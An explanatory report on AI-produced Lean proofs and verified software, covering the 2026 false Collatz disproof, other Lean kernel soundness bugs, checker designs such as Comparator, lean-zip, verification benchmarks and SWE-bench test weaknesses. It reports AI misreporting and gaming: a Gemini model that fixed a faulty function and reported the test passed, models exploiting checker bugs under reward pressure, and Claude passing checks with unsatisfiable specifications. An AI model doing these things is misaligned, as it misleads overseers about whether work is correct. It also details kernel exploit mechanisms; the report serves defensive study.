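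DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the same argument to OpenAI's October papers. They argue that even if the definitions are right and Lean has no bugs, an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, which is whether it was verified. A student can't learn a new technique from it, and anyone who tries to make sense of hundreds of such papers has less time for other mathematics. They challenge OpenAI to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions.

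Their concern about definitions is well founded, as Buzzard's 38 mismatches show. Other parts of their case are weaker. They say that accepting a Lean proof means trusting the model's hidden reasoning, but Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof. They also take the withdrawn manuscripts as a sign that the automated process is fragile, but those manuscripts had no Lean code, which makes them at least as good an argument for more formal checking.

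Knowing only whether a proof is correct can be very valuable. Avigad and colleagues say there now seems to be little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is correct, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. Without the Lean code, experts would have had to decide whether to spend months on an unreadable paper that might be wrong. The result on the zeta function also has immediate consequences, because many theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians do not systematically go back and remove such assumptions, and that the conditional theorems were worth knowing anyway. But anyone who wants to use a theorem's conclusion needs to know whether its assumption holds.

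When a proof fails in Lean, the attempt can also show where the gap is. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long paper arguing that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought it very likely that the paper contained a hidden mistake and suggested formalising it in Lean. Fukui, who had never used Lean, spent months doing this with AI agents. Lean accepted the earlier parts of the argument. To formalise the last part, Fukui had to write out a claim that the manuscript had used without proof, and then saw that the whole result depended on it.

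Avigad and colleagues agree with DeMillo and Lipton that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe how Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team tried to tidy Math, Inc.'s code, then found it easier to discard it and do the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. Mathematicians did not seriously doubt the results, so checking them again added little. Benjamin Friedman makes a more personal objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof and been convinced by it.

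Fukui sees acceptance as still a social process, in which people now decide what the formal statement should be before the proof and try to understand why the theorem is true after it. The Riemann hypothesis is an early test of this. Five days after the release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. Mathematicians can experiment with such simplifications because the kernel checks whether each shorter proof still works. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared within days, although it assumes 13 of the facts it needs for the central step. People therefore seem to be starting to understand the proof now that it has been verified, but it is too early to say how far they will get, and less famous theorems will attract fewer volunteers.

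DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that the checker is also software, written by people who make mistakes. They could cite a recent example from the summer of 2026, when Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

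## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule. If the number is even, you halve it; if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to prove the conjecture false. The code contained no "sorry" and used no extra axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a slightly old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier described a bug in Lean's runtime in *who watches the watchers*, reduced the code to a small proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. The developers pushed a fix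 within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes long extracts from an account of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator.

The kernel accepted an invalid proof here, which is a failure of soundness. With some of OpenAI's papers, it had instead accepted valid proofs of statements that did not match the paper.

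### Why a proof of False proves everything

Suppose a checker has accepted both a statement A and its opposite, "not A". Let C be any other statement, such as "the Collatz conjecture is false". Because A holds, "A or C" also holds. But "not A" rules out A, so C must be true. The same two steps would prove that the Collatz conjecture is true, or that 2 + 2 = 5.

In Lean, any statement follows from a proof of False in one step. The "disproof" therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture, and the same trick would have "proved" or "disproved" any other open problem.

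### What the kernel failed to check

Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, they can define a tree as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested, because the type being defined (tree) appears inside another type (list). To handle it, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of trees" and then checks that type.

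Some types have a parameter that none of their values use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any such parameter and never checked whether the expression given for it was valid. Kumar's code gave an invalid expression for an unused parameter and used the resulting type to derive False.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates the user's text into the kernel's language, checks those parameters and rejects the invalid expression. But a Lean file can also contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can send a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura says the bug is a mistake in the implementation and does not affect Lean's underlying logic.

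The security company VulnCheck gave the bug a severity score of 6.8 out of 10. Its public record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), notes that someone could trigger the bug just by building another person's project. The record also mentions that the published code contained padding designed to defeat the kernel's store of earlier results, and an honest attempt at a proof would not need such padding.

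### Why the second checker failed too

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. The expression was a projection, which takes one part out of a structured value, such as the first number in a pair. Nanoda did not verify that the projection named the right kind of structure. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean. The disproof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old and lacked that fix.

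The proof therefore needed two different bugs and a single expression that exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. If the model had read the report, users are mainly at risk between the announcement of a bug and their next update, but if it found the nanoda bug by itself, users with the latest version of everything are also at risk.

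Either way, the incident shows a limit to what a second checker adds. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million false proofs that arrive at random. That rate doesn't apply to a model that keeps revising its proof until both checkers accept it, because the model is searching for a proof that gets past both.

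### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks and distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. The author of an honest proof may make mistakes but is trying to prove the theorem. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. Reward hacking makes this a sensible precaution, because a model rewarded for any output the checker accepts may exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

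The simplest check is a pair of blue marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks don't appear if that proof is unfinished, but they still appear if it relies on an earlier theorem that is itself unfinished, so the user has to trust whoever wrote the imported files.

The next check is to list the axioms the theorem depends on. This shows whether the proof relies on unfinished earlier theorems or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. This check does not protect against an author who uses a metaprogram to add an unchecked theorem to Lean's records.

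A tool called lean4checker catches simple tricks of that kind by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. It relies on the format of the stored files, which a skilled attacker could corrupt. Its results are also unreliable if building the project has already compromised the computer, which is possible because metaprograms can do anything an ordinary program can. Because it uses the same kernel, it would repeat the kernel's mistakes.

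The strictest check is *Comparator*, a separate tool that Lean's developers built for the AIMO competitions, in which AI models solve mathematics problems. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation also uses it. Before then, Rute (2025) had called for a tool that people could reasonably trust with AI-generated proofs, cash prizes for proofs and very large libraries.

The user writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator builds this file and the submitted solution in a sandbox that restricts what their code can do, then exports both in a plain data format. It confirms that the solution proves the same theorem with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. Finally, it checks the exported proof with Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, with nanoda.

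Users must still trust the sandbox, the operating system, Comparator, Lean's kernel and their own statement of the theorem. If they switch on nanoda, only one of nanoda and Lean's kernel needs to be correct. They must also not have compiled the submitted solution beforehand, because its code might have altered the trusted file.

Comparator cannot judge every kind of question. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true, and the solver must define an answer and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. The questioner expects "true" or "false", but the solver can give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution fills in a definition.

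A false proof that used the Collatz bug could pass all of these checks. Lean (2026) confirmed in its notes on the fix that such a proof could pass even Comparator. Adding nanoda would have helped only if the user had installed the latest version.

### Other bugs found in 2026

People using AI found several other ways to make Lean accept false proofs that summer. The table lists six faults, including the Collatz bug, each with a check that stops a false proof based on it.

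| Fault | Found by | A check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel allowed a stray variable in a definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| Kernel skipped an unused parameter (the Collatz bug) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Current nanoda |
| Kernel gave inconsistent answers about equality | OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| Kernel skipped a check in its handling of propositions | OpenAI, with internal models | Probably lean4lean; nanoda also failed |
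| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| Compiled code disagreed with the logical definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | List of axioms |

Hulin's bug, which Lean fixed on July 22, was the least serious for careful users. According to Lean (2026), the attacking program had to run in the same process as the kernel. A program running there already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

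After the Collatz incident, the developers searched the kernel for similar problems. The August 10 release (Lean, 2026) fixed five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of them could also make Comparator accept an invalid proof if the user had not added an external checker.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which Lean's developers fixed in August. One involved the kernel's record of which expressions it had found to be equal. If the kernel had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal. Its direct comparison sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so whether it treated a and c as equal could depend on what it had compared earlier. With a carefully built definition, this made the kernel contradict itself. Lean (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent turned the bug into two different false proofs, both of which nanoda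 rejects. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists affected versions going back to 4.28.0.

The counter overflow was a bug in Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and deletes the object when none remain. The counter had only 32 bits, so an attacker could make it overflow by creating enough references to one object, and Lean could then delete that object while it was still needed. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime were unaffected.

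The skipped check on propositions is the most worrying of the three bugs, because both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof. Someone who had used Comparator with both checkers would have had no warning. Lean (2026) notes that all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check untrusted proofs.

The last fault in the table was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts a piece of a text. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Trail of Bits used Lean's option to accept the result of compiled code in a proof. They obtained two contradictory facts about the same piece of text and derived a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from them.

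The editor showed its blue marks beside this proof, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry for the compiled code. A user who followed the manual's second check would have seen the problem, whereas the Collatz disproof added no extra entry to the list.

Other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind. Seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant, were also found in 2026 with Claude's help.

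These findings give little reason to doubt earlier Lean proofs. A false proof that relied on a bug will normally fail once developers fix the bug, so anyone can test an old proof by rechecking it with a current kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares checkers, does this for some very large proofs. One is a 1.5-gigabyte file named "navier-stokes-euler", presumably from OpenAI's work. By late November, the official kernel, nanoda and 25 other checkers had accepted it.

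### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the incident in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic. He asks why Lean's kernel has to do so much, but acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could turn up tomorrow.

Isabelle's kernel has no built-in support for types such as lists and trees. Code outside the kernel builds them from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks each step. If that code left out a check, the kernel would normally reject the result. In Lean, the code for nested types is part of the kernel, so a missing check there led Lean to accept a false theorem. HOL Light, a related system, has a kernel of about 500 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Lean's main kernel.

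Lean keeps a complete record of each proof so that other programs can check it. Its larger kernel makes these records much shorter, because they don't have to build every type from the basics. Isabelle and HOL Light don't normally keep such records, which makes it harder to check their proofs with a second program.

De Moura relies on those second checkers. A June 2026 Lean presentation (Lean, 2026) had already argued that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. In the account of the Collatz incident, de Moura maintains that this approach still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, gives another reason for separate programs. Soundness bugs tend to come from errors the original developer never thought of, so that developer's own tests are unlikely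 to find them.

But separate programs are not always independent. The checker that paper describes, lean4lean, is derived directly from the official kernel and inherited the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original. Even so, Lean's developers believe it did not have the bug with propositions that nanoda shared, so a less independent checker can sometimes catch what a more independent one misses.

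Developers of new checkers also have no complete specification to follow. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) asked whether the official kernel, with all its odd behaviour, should count as the specification. If it does, a faithful new checker may copy the kernel's mistakes.

Breitner responded by collecting test cases. The Arena opened in January 2026 and had five checkers by late February and 36 in late November, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. It tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 unusual cases in which either answer is acceptable. Nine checkers still accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but many of the tests come from bugs that people have already found, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

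One of the 97 tests, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, now covers the Collatz bug. It states the missing rule in general terms: a checker must examine the parameter even if the auxiliary type does not contain it. That rule helps someone writing a new checker more than a copy of the corrected code would.

The bugs of 2026 support both Paulson and de Moura. A smaller kernel would probably have prevented the Collatz bug, but not the counter overflow, which was in the software the kernel runs on. Separate checkers caught the overflow, but nanoda and the official kernel both missed the problem with propositions. The two remedies are compatible. Lean's developers could move the construction of nested types out of the kernel and leave only a check of the result inside it.

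That would take time, but anyone can already run a second checker, and it takes little processor time. By the Arena's estimate, nanoda needs about 16 minutes of it to check all of Mathlib, less than half of what the official kernel needs. However, nanoda is switched off in Comparator's example settings.

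## A compression program proved correct, then searched for bugs

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program in it and then prove theorems about what the program does. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude do this for zlib, a widely used C library that compresses and decompresses data. With very little human guidance, Claude wrote a readable Lean version, now called lean-zip, ran zlib's tests on it and proved theorems about it. Leonardo de Moura describes the experiment in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

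### What the theorem covers

The main theorem applies to any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and to every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

So anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the same file back.

A test can check this for only one file at a time. There are about 4.3 billion possible files of exactly four bytes, and 100 million tests would cover less than 3% of them. A proof can cover every file because it is based on the program's steps instead of examples. For example, a much simpler compressor could replace each run of identical letters with a count and the letter, so that "aaaabb" becomes "4a2b". An empty file comes back unchanged. If the method restores every file with n runs, it also restores every file with n + 1, because the extra run becomes one more count and letter, which expand into the same run. Together, these two facts prove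 that the method restores files of any length.

The theorem rules out lost data, but a program could satisfy it without compressing anything, for example if both functions returned their input unchanged. The theorem would also hold if the compressor doubled the size of every file or took a year to finish, or if the two functions used a private format that no other program can read. The original library's tests, which lean-zip passed, help with that last problem. Senjak (2018), who proved a similar theorem in the older proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), also wrote a formal version of the compression standard, so that a proof can compare the format with it.

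The theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor. It does not cover damaged files, files an attacker wrote by hand, or the original C library. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that when a model rewrites software to make it easier to verify, the new version may lack the bug that people wanted to find. Its authors once gave an early Gemini model a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked the model to test it. The model corrected the function, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it passed.

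De Moura thinks the 1-gigabyte limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. It comes from "fuel", a counter that limits a function's steps, which makes it easy to prove that the function ends. Claude picked a size limit for which the fuel would always be enough. By June, Lean was presenting a version that lets the user set the maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data within that limit.

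### 105.8 million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, then gave the code to a Claude agent. Gopinathan didn't mention that the code was verified, because knowing this might have made the agent give up early.

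The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105.8 million runs in all. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib and used several tools that detect memory errors. It found no memory errors in the proved code but found two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program runs on. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It stores the total as a 64-bit number, which cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total passes that limit, restarts from zero and ends up as 23. The program can then copy far more than 23 bytes into the space, overwriting whatever lies next to it in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this, and every version of Lean up to then had the bug.

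The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file has a header that gives the size of its contents, and the reader used this number without checking it against the actual length of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size before using it.

The overflow was a fault in the trusted base, because every proof about a Lean program relies on the runtime working correctly. The crash came from a missing specification, because lean-zip's theorems cover compression and decompression but not the archive reader. The reader needed a theorem about arbitrary files, because a proof that archives survive a round trip covers only files that lean-zip writes, and lean-zip would never write a false size in a header. One such theorem is that the reader never tries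 to read more bytes than the file contains. Both attacks put a false size in the same header field, so a reader with that property would have stopped both, but the overflow would have remained a danger to other Lean programs.

Gopinathan compares this with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Researchers who tested CompCert with randomly generated programs in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified parts that optimise the code.

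The search found no bugs in lean-zip's proved code, but this is limited evidence that the proofs helped. Lean prevents many memory errors by design, so an unverified Lean program might have done as well. Fuzzing one in the same way would show how much the proofs contributed. The agent's tools also mainly detected crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem rules out wrong output.

### Models that write code with proofs

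Proofs about programs used to take a great deal of work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Inspired by lean-zip, the blog's author wrote a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format. AI models proved four properties of its decoding tables in about 20 minutes, including that every step leads to a valid entry in the table. The decompressor is still about ten times slower than the standard tool, and none of the four properties concerns speed.

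Benchmarks show the same change. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked nine models to write programs that met them, along with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus, which is for Rust programs, rely on automatic solvers for much of the proof, while Lean at that time left more of it to the model. Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean tasks from this benchmark when it could search Lean's mathematics library and revise its work over up to 50 calls.

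*VERINA* (2025) consists of 189 small Lean tasks. According to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026), the best systems in the original evaluation proved about 11% of them. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's prover later proved 160 of the specifications correct and 23 false. By October 2026, the prover in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had settled all 189.

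Results also improved sharply on harder problems from programming competitions. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a specification and a correct Rust program for each problem, and the best model proved that the two matched in 13.8% of cases. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. Half the proofs took under three and a half minutes, and the median cost was $1.20.

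| Benchmark | What the model must do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (Lean) | Write a program and prove that it meets a given specification | 27%, nine models combined | 95% of 423 tasks |
| VERINA | Prove that a given program meets a given specification | about 11% | all proved or refuted |
| VeriContest | The same, for Rust programs | 13.8% | all proved, in Lean |
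| CLEVER | Write the specification too, and prove it equivalent to a reference | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |

The later systems usually had more attempts and better tools, so the table does not compare models alone. Serbanuta and colleagues also make the verifier they tested. But when they gave Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs and used the benchmark's own Verus checker, the model failed on only one. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the model.

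*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* introduces a set of 2,000 statements about translated programs. The prover that settled all of VERINA left almost half of these statements open. It proved 84% of the specifications for edge cases but only 31% of the explicit contracts, which state what a program requires and returns.

### Correct programs for the wrong specification

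CLEVER's score remains low largely because of the benchmark itself. A model first writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited all 161 references with three AI agents and found 80 that were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

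Fifteen of the references used "and" where they needed "if". For example, suppose a program should return the largest entry of a list if the list is not empty. A specification that requires the list to be non-empty *and* the result to be its largest entry is false for an empty list, so no program can satisfy it. Another task used the Collatz sequence in a way that depended on the unsolved Collatz conjecture.

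Loose specifications are more dangerous, as weak theorem statements are in mathematics. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were flawed. Those 34 programs may still have been right, but the proofs did not establish that. When Sosso and colleagues let the agents use their own specifications instead, Claude completed 151 of the 157 tasks that were otherwise feasible. This is a better measure of Claude's ability, although the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid. The researchers did inspect Claude's judgements.

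The equivalence check also had a loophole. Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, because both reject every program. Claude passed the check this way on two tasks, even though neither specification was usable.

An even larger gap appears when a system can pass without stating what its program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny code and converts it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to a set of short exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had checked such things as whether these programs would finish, but not whether their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification file.

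The 1.9% measures form, since a postcondition can be good without mentioning that file. Vempaty and colleagues also blame the way people report results more than the system, whose example prompt contained no postconditions. Their own system requires every program to refer to its specification, yet 11.5% of its accepted programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another. In their example of how this can happen, the specification for "return the largest number" requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

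Models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) concerned pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6. The usual success rate can hide such errors. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), Kimi K2.7 Code's Rust programs passed at exactly the same rate with the model's own specifications as with the researchers' complete ones, but the model's covered far fewer of the requirements.

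Tests can catch many of these faults if people run them on the specification instead of the program. Xie and colleagues turned most of VeriContest's postconditions into small programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers, which exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. For example, one task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if it was absent, but the original postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

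*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that nine minutes of such testing, run automatically on a laptop, found 13 faults in VERINA. The same method found 18 in CLEVER, where the later audit found 80. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for whole software projects, lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or contradicts the others. This uses the agents' skill at proving to repair the benchmark, but it cannot reveal a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

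### Extending proof to AI that acts in the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the physical world. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

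Suppose an AI system designs the dosing rule for an insulin pump. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per day. The system would then have to supply a proof that its rule stays within that limit. If the world model left out blocked tubes, the proof would not cover them, just as lean-zip's proofs did not cover the runtime.

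Proving such things directly about a large neural network looks unrealistic. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls this approach a nonstarter because, even for toy models on a toy problem, the work one method required grew almost with the cube of the model's width. Doubling the width would take nearly eight times as much work. Instead, the network can propose a short dosing rule with a proof, like the untrusted supplier in Necula's proof-carrying code, and people can verify the rule rather than the network.

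The world model is harder to avoid. Critics object that a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of the physical world over a short period. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of nuclear reactor control software, where a full proof might have to include the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. People can leave uncertain parts of the model unspecified, so that the proof holds however those parts behave, but many useful guarantees need definite assumptions. For example, no insulin dosing rule is safe if the model allows any reaction to insulin.

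Defenders can reply that engineers already trust bridges built from approximate models, with a margin for error. This argument is good for narrow systems such as the pump, but weaker for an AI system that searches through many plans for one that passes the check. Such a search may well favour plans that pass only because the world model is wrong.

Harm may be even harder to define formally. Doctors can give safe limits for blood sugar, but there is no comparable definition of harm for a general assistant. Experts got many of the benchmark specifications wrong, even though those programs were short and had known correct answers to test against. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* acknowledges that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor contains value judgements. De Moura argues that formal specifications at least make those judgements explicit, so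 other people can examine and dispute them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop Dalrymple's approach. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple, is also involved in a project much closer to lean-zip. According to Lean, his Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and Lean's developers to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. That project also needs assumptions about attackers and computers, but it does not need a model of the physical world or a general definition of harm.

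## Bug fixes judged by whether the tests pass

Few programs have a formal specification to prove them against, so developers usually judge a change by running tests. Researchers measure AI coding agents the same way. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 and consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that the project's developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

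The patch then counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the patch has broken anything else. The project's own developers wrote or updated most of the tests when they fixed the bug.

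In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro followed in 2025, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its fixes often span several files, and each task includes a list of requirements.

### How a wrong patch passes and a right one fails

Suppose someone reports that this function crashes when the list is empty:

```
def average(numbers):
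    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The developer makes the function return 0 for an empty list and adds a test for that case alongside two older tests. Two agents then attempt the same task. The table shows what their versions return.

| Call | Result the test requires | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| average([]) | 0 | None | 0 |
| average([4]) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| average([2, 4]) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
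| average([2, "n/a"]) | no test | error | 0 |

Patch A returns None, Python's marker for no value, because an empty list has no average. The report didn't specify what the function should return, so this is a reasonable fix, but it fails the first test. Patch B returns 0 whenever anything goes wrong. It passes all three tests, but it now gives a list containing stray text an average of 0, without warning the user that the data is bad.

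In the formula for the share of accepted outputs that are right, overly strict tests lower c, the chance that a right patch passes, and weak tests raise f, the chance that a wrong one passes.

### How often wrong patches pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined patches from three AI tools that had passed on SWE-bench Verified (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's whole test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a model write new tests to check whether each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 29.6% did. A difference is not always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% definitely wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

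One of the wrong patches is much like patch B. SymPy, an algebra library, reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would accept points with imaginary coordinates.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,487 accepted attempts by newer models on five benchmarks. An AI agent read each attempt, looked for requirements in the task description that the attempt might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour being tested. Of the accepted attempts, 34.4% failed at least one such test. The table gives the results for the three largest benchmarks.

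| Benchmark | Who wrote the original tests | Accepted attempts | Share that failed a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The projects' developers | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The projects' developers, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | The benchmark's creators | 2,848 | 43.5% |

The figure for DeepSWE is surprising, because its creators wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. It also conflicts with *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which reports that a model reviewed 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches and judged only 12 of them wrong, less than 1%. Models made the final judgement in both studies, and they probably applied very different standards. An agent that searches a large patch for any unmet requirement, including implied ones, will find far more faults than one that checks whether the patch works.

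Yao and colleagues also tried an audit that saved work by reusing tests across attempts at the same task. It rejected more attempts than the full audit did, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. The measured rate of wrong patches on DeepSWE therefore depends heavily on the audit method, and the true rate is very uncertain.

Wrong patches can also get into training data. Rajan used a model to review 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference fix and that developers had used to train an open model. Rajan found that 6.9% of them were wrong.

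### How often right patches fail

OpenAI looked for the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. In 59.4% of these tasks, the tests or the description had a serious flaw. Most often, the tests required some detail of the original fix that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the developer happened to add, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

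OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to pass even for a perfect programmer. An agent that scores well above 84% may therefore be using information that is not in the task.

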